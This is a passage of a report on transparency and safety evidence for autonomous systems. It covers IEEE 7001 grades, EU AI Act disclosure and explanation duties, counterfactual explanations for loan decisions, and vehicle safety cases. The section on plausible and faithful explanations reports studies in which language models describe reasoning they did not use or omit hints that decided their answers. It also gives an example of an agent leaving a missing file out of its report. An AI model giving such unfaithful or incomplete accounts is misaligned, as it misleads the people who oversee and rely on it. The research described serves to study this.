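The cleaner's grade for investigators is hard to reach. Level 3 requires a log that follows an existing standard, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that none existed for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then presented a first draft of an open standard for a recorder of sensor data, movements and control decisions. Privacy is also a difficulty. nextVac promises that the log will contain no personal data, but the levels are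 cumulative, so the cleaner must also record its surroundings, which in a hospital corridor include patients. The company would have to record an accident without identifying the person who was hurt.

### Grading a driverless taxi

A hypothetical driverless taxi shows how widely the grades for a single product can differ. The grades below are examples based on the draft's levels, not a published assessment.

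The taxi is an ordinary car model with small built-in sensors. Passengers can read help pages about how it behaves and watch a screen that shows the vehicles and pedestrians around it. The help pages meet level 1 for users. The screen adds nothing to the grade because it only shows what the car has detected. Passengers cannot use it to ask why the car braked or what it would do if an ambulance came up behind. They may not miss these explanations much. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), transparency in a car that can handle all traffic situations is not necessarily critical to safety and serves more to increase trust and comfort, whereas a driver who may have to take over needs to know when the car is handing back control.

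For the public, the taxi gets 0. Nothing on the outside identifies it as driverless, so a pedestrian at a crossing may try to make eye contact with a driver who isn't there. The company publishes a clear account of what its cameras record, which would count towards level 2, but the taxi must meet level 1 first. A lit sign on the roof would raise the grade at little cost.

Certifiers receive test reports, a description of the system and a runnable simulation, but no source code, so the taxi earns level 3 for this audience. Investigators receive a recording of the surroundings, a time-stamped log of events that includes the car's decisions and the reasons for them, and software to replay it all. This would earn level 5 if the log followed an open or industry standard, but the company uses its own format, so the taxi gets only level 2. The grade seems harsh, but investigators can read the log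 only with the company's software, so they can't easily check either one.

The company also has certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes and complete audit trails. These earn the taxi level 4 for lawyers, its highest grade, although none of them describes how the car drives. Winfield and colleagues expect lawyers to also use the evidence available to users, certifiers and investigators. But the grades are independent, so a high grade for lawyers does not guarantee that this evidence exists.

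| Audience | RoboTED | Hospital cleaner (planned) | Driverless taxi (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The average of the taxi's grades is 2, which is no help to the pedestrian.

### Objections and replies

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues expected every robot on the market to come with a manual, so by their own account practically every robot already complied. They reply that the minimum might be adequate for a harmless product with a narrow use, but that it would be misleading to report only that a system complies, without giving the whole assessment, audience by audience. The full assessment answers the objection for anyone who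 reads it. But the taxi company could truthfully print "complies with IEEE 7001" in an advertisement, and few people who saw it would ask which audience the claim covered.

The standard also sets no minimum level for a given degree of risk. Winfield and colleagues expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others, but they think needs vary too much between systems and uses for a general rule. They recommend an ethical risk assessment under the British standard BS 8611. BS 8611, as quoted in Robohub's *RoboTed*, defines an ethical hazard as "a potential source of ethical harm" and includes damage to psychological, societal and environmental well-being. But the maker usually carries out the assessment, and a maker that underestimates the risk will set itself too low a level. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the levels for a class of product, such as driverless taxis.

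Some of the upper levels required techniques that did not yet exist in usable form. In 2021, methods for answering "why" and "what if" questions were only emerging in robotics, and verifying systems that learn was still a research problem. The working group deliberately set these levels to push designers beyond current good practice. Winfield and colleagues also argue that grading a learning system is especially valuable when it exposes gaps.

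That is a reasonable aim for a voluntary standard, but it makes the text harder to use in law. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, reviewed an October 2021 draft for the European Commission's research service. They found it useful for human oversight and record-keeping, particularly its guidance on logging a system's decisions, intermediate states and internal events. But they warned that the highest levels might be difficult to achieve or depend on experimental methods, whereas the Commission had asked for consolidated and robust methods.

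Language models have since made it easy for a robot to answer "why did you just do that?" fluently, but the standard also requires the answer to be honest. If a robot swerves because of a faulty sensor and tells its owner that it was being careful, an assessor can see that the robot answers questions, but may need an investigator's log to discover that the answer is false. The working group disagreed about whether explanations should replace raw information, since an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. Explanations can also make users over-confident, and RoboTED's explanations might reveal private information about the child who owns it.

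Another weakness is that the five audiences have no obvious place for people whom a system judges. When a bank uses a program to recommend loans, the clerk is the user. The applicant seems to belong with the public, but the draft's levels for the public concern the machine's identity and the data it collects, not the reasons for a decision. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, puts affected people in the same group as users and all experts in another. Guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, also covers the explanations that subjects of AI systems need. Both schemes serve the loan applicant better, although the catalogue's single group of experts combines certifiers, who need to repeat the tests, with investigators, who need the log.

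### Adoption and rival schemes

Winfield and colleagues proposed judging IEEE 7001's success by whether people applied it to real systems and whether it led to more specific standards, such as ones for vehicles or healthcare. There is little sign of these specific standards so far. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, and the American National Standards Institute's standards shop lists no amendments or corrections to IEEE 7001. IEEE makes a standard inactive if it goes ten years without a revision.

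*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes the clearest practical use of the standard, a laboratory experiment on how people respond to a humanlike service robot. In one condition, the researchers followed the standard's specifications for users, the public and bystanders by having the robot give more and better information and gesture as it spoke, and by putting signs in the room. This shows that designers can turn the standard into features of a working robot, but the experimenters had no trade secrets to protect and no liability for a product on sale. The standard also appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which makes it easier to find but is not evidence that any company uses it.

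Soler Garrido and colleagues had encouraged Europe's standards bodies to find ways of using the IEEE's work. In November 2025 those bodies instead adopted ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which their own AI committee had helped to prepare. Adoption alone does not give the standard legal effect under the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 12792 classifies information instead of grading systems. Its categories cover a system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the underlying model and the datasets. They include precluded uses, known limitations, computing costs and the source of the data, and the standard explains how each item matters to different people. A buyer could turn them into a thorough list of documents to request from a supplier. The standard would be less useful for deciding whether a robot needs a recorder or a way of answering questions, which the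 maker has to build in. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for it, while the IEEE standard is free.

The IEEE also has another scheme that partly competes with 7001. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) sets out criteria for CertifAIEd, a certification programme, and carries a notice that it is not an IEEE standard. Its three levels are layers of increasingly detailed criteria, not grades. Assessors look at six factors that promote transparency, such as good governance, and at three that inhibit it: obfuscation, concern about liability and the protection of trade secrets. The inhibiting factors direct assessors to a company's motives for withholding information, which they would miss if they only checked for a manual or a log.

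*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) also proposes a scale from 0 to 5, but uses the same one for all audiences. At level 2, a system must recognise for itself when its behaviour needs explaining, whereas the user has to activate the IEEE's "why" function. At level 5, it must explain its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group. This describes an ideal well, but a single scale cannot show that the taxi company tells certifiers a great deal and pedestrians nothing.

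Such differences also appear outside robotics. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy, and found that current transparency practice served the users worst.

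## Notices and explanations for users, bystanders and people affected

People who deal with an autonomous system may need to know that a machine is acting, what it can and cannot do, and why it made a particular decision. The EU's AI Act covers these needs in separate articles for different groups. Article 50 protects anyone who talks to a machine or sees what it produces, Article 13 covers information for businesses that use high-risk systems, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions about them. A loan applicant, who is the person most affected by the decision, may get nothing from Articles 50 and 13.

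### Knowing that a machine is acting

The four duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

| What the system does | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
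|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI; lawful use against crime, unless the public reports crimes through the system |
| Generates or alters images, video, audio or text | Provider | Add machine-readable marks that make the output detectable as artificial | Standard editing; minor changes; lawful use against crime |
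| Recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it that it is operating | Lawful use against crime |
| Produces deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for; lawful use against crime; lighter rules for deepfakes in art and satire |

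Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Existing chatbots had no grace period. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover the duty to disclose, so a recruitment chatbot from 2025 still has to identify itself as AI. Free and open-source systems are also covered, but people who use AI only for private purposes have none of the deployer's duties.

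Providers have to give the notice by the first interaction, in a form people can perceive and understand. The Commission accepts a chatbot's opening line, a label at the top of an email that an agent has written, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It rejects a sentence in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can detect, and an announcement that "Services on this website use AI". Calling the program an "assistant" is not enough, since a person can be an assistant too.

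One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission worries that people stop noticing repeated banners, but it expects reminders where the risk is greater, as with AI companions, financial advice or services that children use. A system must also disclose what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused. This may help more than the opening banner, because people get the information when they want it.

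A company does not have to tell a customer that an employee used AI to draft a reply if the employee reviewed it properly before sending it. But the company cannot avoid the duty to notify customers merely because an employee could have stepped in. The duty also does not cover programs that work in the background, so an applicant whose form goes into a credit-scoring program gets no notice under Article 50. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but it will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

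Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. But around the time the duties began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for enforcing the Act.

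### When the machine is obvious

Providers do not have to tell people that they are interacting with a machine if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect member of the likely audience. The European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal does not.

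The exception is hard to apply to a delivery robot on the pavement. The robot's visible mechanical parts count in favour of the exception, but it travels among small children and people with dementia, and the Commission does not let providers rely on the exception where the public includes vulnerable people for whom the machine is less obvious. Read strictly, that condition could require almost every robot in a public place to announce itself. It seems more sensible to ask whether anyone in the street is likely to mistake the particular robot for a person or an animal, and few people would mistake a six-wheeled plastic delivery robot for either.

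### Agents that act for someone else

An AI agent that books tables or negotiates contracts often deals with people who never chose to use it. According to the Commission, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If its provider cannot predict whether the agent will meet people, the provider must build it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, including when it has relied on another agent's output.

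Naming the person behind the agent is more valuable than disclosing that the agent is an AI system. When an agent books a table and nobody comes, the restaurant owner already suspects that software made the booking, and needs to know whom to charge. But Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty that legislators did not write.

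A name also helps little if the agent can give a false one. The Commission therefore suggests verifiable credentials, such as electronic attestations in the EU's digital identity wallets, and asks that agents identify themselves verifiably "to the extent feasible". Until such credentials are common, the restaurant owner will mostly have to trust the name the agent gives.

### Lamps on self-driving cars

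Article 50 of the AI Act does little for pedestrians around self-driving cars, because it is not among the few provisions of the Act that apply to high-risk AI in vehicles. A voice assistant in the cabin is a separate system, and its provider probably has to ensure that users are told they are talking to an AI.

An external lamp could serve as a notice to people on the street that a car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz announced in 2023 that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps that light up while a car's automated driving system is engaged. A lamp is most informative on a car that a person sometimes drives, because a police officer who sees someone watching a film at the wheel cannot otherwise tell whether that person is supposed to be driving.

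On a robotaxi with an empty front seat, the lamp mainly saves pedestrians from looking for a driver. It does not show whether the car has detected them, which is what they most need to know at a crossing.

### What the machine can and cannot do

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions with every high-risk system. The instructions are for deployers, such as banks and employers, and the article appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 13*, part of an online edition of the amended Act. They must cover:

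- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, including foreseeable misuse;
- its performance for particular groups of people, and the data it needs;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of the first assessment;
- human oversight, maintenance, software updates, and how to collect and interpret the logs.

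The information has to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is difficult because concise instructions leave things out and complete ones are long.

Suppose that a credit-scoring program wrongly rejects 4% of reliable borrowers overall, but 9% of those who are self-employed. A bank that knows only the first figure has no reason to treat anyone differently. If it also knows the second, it can send self-employed applicants to a loan officer. But Article 13 requires performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate". The provider first decides what is appropriate, and an authority can disagree later only if it discovers that the figure exists.

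The article also has a general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the program's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but again only "where applicable", so a provider whose program has no such features can leave this item out. The general requirement still applies, so a program that produced nothing except "refuse" would be hard to defend.

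None of this information has to reach the loan applicant, and Article 13, like the other high-risk duties, does not apply to driverless cars.

### Names that promise too much

Far more people see a product's name than read its manual. A driver who buys a car with a feature called "self-driving" may reasonably conclude that she can stop watching the road, even if there is a warning against this deep in the manual.

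Britain will ban the use of specific words, such as "self-driving", to describe unapproved vehicles. This rule is easy to enforce, but companies can avoid it by inventing a word that suggests the same thing. The Automated Vehicles Act therefore also makes it an offence, more broadly, to communicate in ways that are likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

California has used a broader test since 2023. Carmakers and dealers may not name or describe a driver-assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive itself. They must also give the buyer a separate notice describing the feature's functions and limits.

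In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla stated on its website that the features required a driver's active supervision, but the department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not fix the problem. That argument is persuasive because a disclaimer informs only the people who read it, and they must then decide which of the company's two statements to believe.

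Other products come under general consumer law. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. The European Commission points out that duties under consumer law apply even when a customer is obviously dealing with AI. A company could breach the directive by selling an office agent as fully autonomous when a person needs to check each step, even if every customer knows the agent is software.

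### The right to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Scholars long disagreed about whether this created a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and *On the path to the future* noted that it was also unclear how much detail the law required.

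The Court of Justice answered much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK a poor risk. CK asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and they disputed in the Austrian courts how much it had to reveal.

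The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because CK could not be expected to understand either. The Court added that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

Companies often object that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Under the GDPR's preamble, a person's access to data should not harm trade secrets, but companies should not use this as a reason to withhold all information.

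The GDPR right to an explanation does not cover every decision in which a person takes part. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the decision is probably not solely automated, and the applicant may not have this right.

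Article 86 of the AI Act helps to close this gap. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers significant decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it still applies when a loan officer is involved. If the applicant considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the bank must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

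The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc called its added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. In the loan officer's case, for example, an applicant could otherwise lose her right to an explanation because the bank had put a person at the end of the process, even if that person could not explain the score either.

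The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This is a better test than whether the consumer found the explanation clear, since a clear explanation can omit an incorrect fact on which the decision was based.

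Article 86 covers most of the uses in Annex III, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that it excludes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also doesn't cover driverless cars, because they are high-risk under Annex I, so a pedestrian cannot use it to find out why a robotaxi failed to stop.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that legislators did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the right applies only once Annex III systems are classified as high-risk, which happens on 2 December 2027, so in practice it probably begins then. People may have to wait longer if a bank assesses them with an older, exempt program.

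### A refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose that a bank uses a very simple program to decide on loans. It awards one point for every 100 euros of monthly income and two for every year in the applicant's current job, and deducts six for each missed payment in the past two years:

score = income ÷ 100 + 2 × years in job − 6 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant earns 2,300 euros a month, has been in her job for five years and has one missed payment on record. She scores 23 + 10 − 6 = 27, and the program refuses her.

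The bank could send her the formula, which is a good explanation here because she can check the arithmetic and see exactly how much each fact counted. But a real scoring program may combine hundreds of variables, and its formula would be as useless to her as it would have been to CK.

The bank could instead list the factors it used: income, time in the job and payment record. She would then know what mattered, and she may notice that the bank used something it should have ignored. But she would not know how much each factor counted. She also would not know how close she came, since an applicant who scored 3 would receive the same list.

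A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Here the bank could write: "With 300 euros more income a month you would have been accepted." The extra income would have brought her to exactly 30 points. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed looking for the smallest change that would produce the desired result. A bank can find this change by running the program repeatedly with altered data, so it does not need to understand how the program works or reveal the whole formula.

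Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. Without the missed payment, this applicant would also have been accepted, as that would have given her 33 points. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, she needs the counterfactual about the payment, because it would lead her to the mistake. The one about her income would lead her to seek a pay rise instead. A bank that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can therefore hide the best ground for a complaint without saying anything false.

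Whoever writes the search also has to decide what counts as the smallest change, because there is no natural way to compare 300 euros of income with one missed payment. The search may select something the applicant cannot change, such as her age.

People can also easily mistake a counterfactual for advice. If she finds a new job that pays 2,600 euros, her years in the job fall to zero and her score drops to 26 + 0 − 6 = 20. The bank's statement was true with everything else held constant, but the new job changed both her pay and her years in the job. The bank may also have changed the formula by the time she applies again.

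For most refused applicants, the most useful explanation would probably be a short list of factors with two or three counterfactuals, provided that it includes every item of data that alone could have changed the result. An expert who suspects discrimination would still need the formula, or at least permission to run the program on many invented applicants.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

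An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who hears it, and faithful if it identifies what produced the decision. It can easily be one without the other. The bank could tell the applicant that it refused her because her job was insecure, and she might well believe it, even though the program had never assessed her job security. The Court requires a faithful explanation, because the company must explain the principles "actually applied".

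The difference between a plausible explanation and an accurate one matters more now that language models can write explanations for their own decisions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

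Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the same problem on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

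Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The hints were also artificial, and the models could often have reached an answer without them. A model may reveal more of its reasoning when the problem is so hard that it needs to write the steps down. But the experiment shows that a detailed and reasonable account can omit the decisive influence, and a customer who reads only the account cannot tell.

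An outsider can test a lending system the same way. Suppose a language model refuses a loan application and cites low income. The tester can resubmit the application with a higher income, and then with the original income and a different postcode. If only the postcode changes the decision, the stated reason was false. The tester needs permission to run the system many times, which an individual applicant rarely has.

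The test is also easier to run on loan decisions than on robots. A bank can resubmit an application with one detail changed, but nobody can repeat a delivery robot's trip exactly with only one pedestrian removed. Engineers can replay the episode in a simulator, though the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly, like the bank's one-line formula. It argues that a completely faithful explanation of a complex model would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. It also argues that, with structured data, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones. The argument is strong for credit scoring but weaker for a car that has to recognise a cyclist in the rain, because nobody knows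 how to write a short formula for that.

AI agents add a further difficulty because their users often rely on the agents' own reports of their work. A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, if a manager asks an agent to check a year's invoices and the agent does not report that the March file was missing, the manager will believe that the March invoices were checked.

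## The safety evidence regulators see before approval

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a driverless car before it carries anyone, and no fixed set of tests can determine whether the car is safe enough. They are therefore turning to the safety case, in which the manufacturer makes claims about the vehicle and supports them with evidence.

Fixed tests work well for brakes because a car that stops within the permitted distance on a test track will stop in much the same distance on any similar road. But a driving system that handles ten staged crossings correctly may fail at a crossing it wasn't tested on, where a child steps out from behind a van. A manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can also tune its software to pass them.

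HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, recommended that manufacturers of low-speed automated vehicles submit a safety case report instead of going through prescriptive approval, because the technology was changing quickly and nobody had a standard method of proving it safe. The report would contain evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the hazard analysis, the test results and the company's safety management. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines the two approaches by supplementing performance tests with the manufacturer's own documentation, because driving systems are so complex.

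### Why test miles are not enough

Suppose that careful drivers hit a pedestrian once in every 10 million approaches to a crossing where someone is waiting (an invented figure). If a driverless car faces the same small risk *p* at each approach, its chance of getting through *n* approaches without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest risk consistent with a collision-free record at 95% confidence. The manufacturer therefore needs about 30 million approaches without a collision to show, at that confidence level, that its car is no worse than a careful driver.

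A fleet of 100 test cars, each meeting 50 pedestrians a day at crossings, would take more than 16 years to record about 30 million encounters. By then the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times, and the early results might be of little use in judging the current version.

Near misses partly solve this problem because they are more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 European Commission paper that tested warning measures on driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer can collect such measures long before it has enough crash data. They are still indirect evidence, because a car can keep a safe distance from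 other vehicles and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

### One claim, taken apart

A hypothetical safety case might include the claim that "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings".

The manufacturer first has to limit its safety claim to the car's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it designed the car to drive in. These might be marked crossings in one district, at up to 50 km/h, in rain but not in snow. It then divides the claim into smaller ones that it can test.

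| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects people at or near the crossing | Road recordings in which staff have marked every pedestrian; track tests with dummies in rain and low sun | The recordings include wheelchair users, small children and people carrying large objects |
| It predicts who is about to cross | Thousands of simulated crossings with different walking speeds | Simulated pedestrians hesitate and turn back as real ones do |
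| It stops in time | Braking tests on wet and dry track | The tyres and road are no worse than those on the track |
| It still stops safely if a part fails | Faults that engineers introduce on the track and in simulation | Faults occur one at a time |
| It stops operating outside its limits | Road trials with weather records | The car notices when rain turns to snow |

Regulators can check the third sub-claim with arithmetic. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, it travels 7 metres before braking and 24 metres while braking, so it needs 31 metres to stop. If its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian in rain at 35 metres, it stops with 4 metres to spare.

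With worn tyres or a greasy surface, the braking figure might fall from 4 to 3. The car would then need 39 metres to stop and would reach the crossing first. The claim fails because one assumption was false, even though the track test and sensor data were sound. The manufacturer could respond by limiting the car to 40 km/h in rain, which cuts the stopping distance on the worse surface to about 26 metres. A good safety case shows an engineer which assumption the result depends on and what to change.

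A safety claim can also fail because of how its terms are defined. In May 2026, experts preparing the UN rules considered a proposal to count animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, and some questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects. If a manufacturer defines "pedestrian" too narrowly, its tests may never include a person lying on the crossing.

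Even if all five sub-claims are true, someone still has to argue that together they establish the main claim. The table doesn't cover a pedestrian who waves the car through, and a car that brakes whenever anyone stands near the kerb would satisfy all five while blocking the street.

### What the UN rules require

The two UN regulations of June 2026 make this kind of argument a condition of approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict tests with pass marks.

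A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks. It should specify, for example, who investigates when a test car brakes late, who can stop a software release, and which tests engineers must repeat after an update. It covers the driving system from development until after deployment. According to Sidley's account, the draft includes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An audit can show that a company has a sound procedure for investigating late braking, but it can't show that the car brakes in time.

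The regulations also require manufacturers to show that their test tools are credible. This matters most for simulation, which can put a car through more pedestrian encounters in a night than a test fleet has in a year. If a simulator overestimates grip on wet roads, millions of simulated tests will make the car look safer than it is. One check is to run the same scenario in the simulator and on the track and compare where the car stops. Authorities can assess the tools and demand further tests, but they need staff who understand simulators. GlobalAutoRegs lists the qualifications of authorities and technical services, levels of credibility and safety margins among the unresolved issues in a wider UN discussion of virtual testing. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) describes the resulting framework as one in which no single validation method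 is sufficient.

The safety case brings this material together to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The driving requirements are broad. In the draft that Sidley describes, one states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and none sets a numerical threshold. Manufacturers can therefore use any technology, but authorities have no number to enforce.

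The drafters are also still finding gaps in the text. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper on inconsistencies between the requirements and the provisions for assessing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements had no specific assessment provision, and some provisions had no corresponding requirement. Two authorities could check different things in the same safety case, even though under the 1958 agreement an approval from either would give access to the other's market. A workshop on implementing the rules first met on 15 October to share interpretations.

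A safety case is hard to fit into American vehicle law, because federal safety standards have to be specific and objective. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management and safety cases. It is due to take comments until 31 July 2027.

### How good is a competent and careful driver?

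Under the UN regulations, a driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That driver is hypothetical, so someone has to work out how they would drive.

Under guidance proposed for the regulations, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it defines and applies the concept, and no single approach counts as better than another. A manufacturer might model how soon an attentive driver would notice a pedestrian and brake, then compare its car with the model. Or it might list what such a driver does at a crossing and show that the car does the same. Assuming a slow reaction time for the model driver makes the target easier to meet, so the authority has to examine the model as closely as the car.

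Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison with a hypothetical driver was useful as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria. Manufacturers need to know what they are certifying, and the agency needs a way to check it when questions arise.

The EU's 2022 rules instead define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This may be an easier standard to meet, because ordinary drivers include tired and drunk ones. Since the definition covers overall risk, a robotaxi that greatly reduced injuries to passengers but slightly increased injuries to pedestrians could meet the standard, even though the pedestrians didn't choose to ride in it.

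### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if that feature can do so safely and legally. When judging safety, the Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The UK government's draft of June 2026 contains ten. In short, a self-driving vehicle should:

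1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. operate autonomously only within its design limits;
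10. suit the territory where it will operate.

The sixth principle addresses the trade-off that the EU definition appears to allow, though "disproportionate" leaves room for some increase. The list sets no thresholds, and having regard to a principle is a weaker requirement than satisfying it, so the minister keeps considerable discretion.

The Act requires the principles to aim for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers, and the government has proposed "equivalent". This choice follows years of disagreement. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they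 disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

Critics think the proposed standard is unambitious for a machine that never gets drunk or distracted. They also argue that it could weaken public acceptance. Research by DG Cities, which the government cites, found that a higher level of safety could significantly increase support. The government replies that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, and that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay the safety benefits of automated vehicles. One respondent feared that overcautious cars would provoke aggressive driving.

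Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a standard above "careful and competent" in a way that could be measured. That is true, but the government's chosen standard has the same problem. Its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and people in its public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. The argument that a higher standard would cause delay is stronger, but only if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, because otherwise delay does no harm.

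The British government has mostly avoided the problem of measurement by judging behaviour instead of outcomes. It rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results and collision figures arrive after the decision to authorise. British officials have adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an approach modelled on a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

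Passing a driving test is weaker evidence of safe driving for software than for a person. People's skills carry over from one street to the next, so an examiner who watches a learner handle twenty crossings can reasonably expect her to manage the twenty-first. Software may handle the first twenty perfectly and then mistake a person in a carnival costume for a street sign. The test is still useful for finding bad driving.

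### The reliance on Waymo's figures

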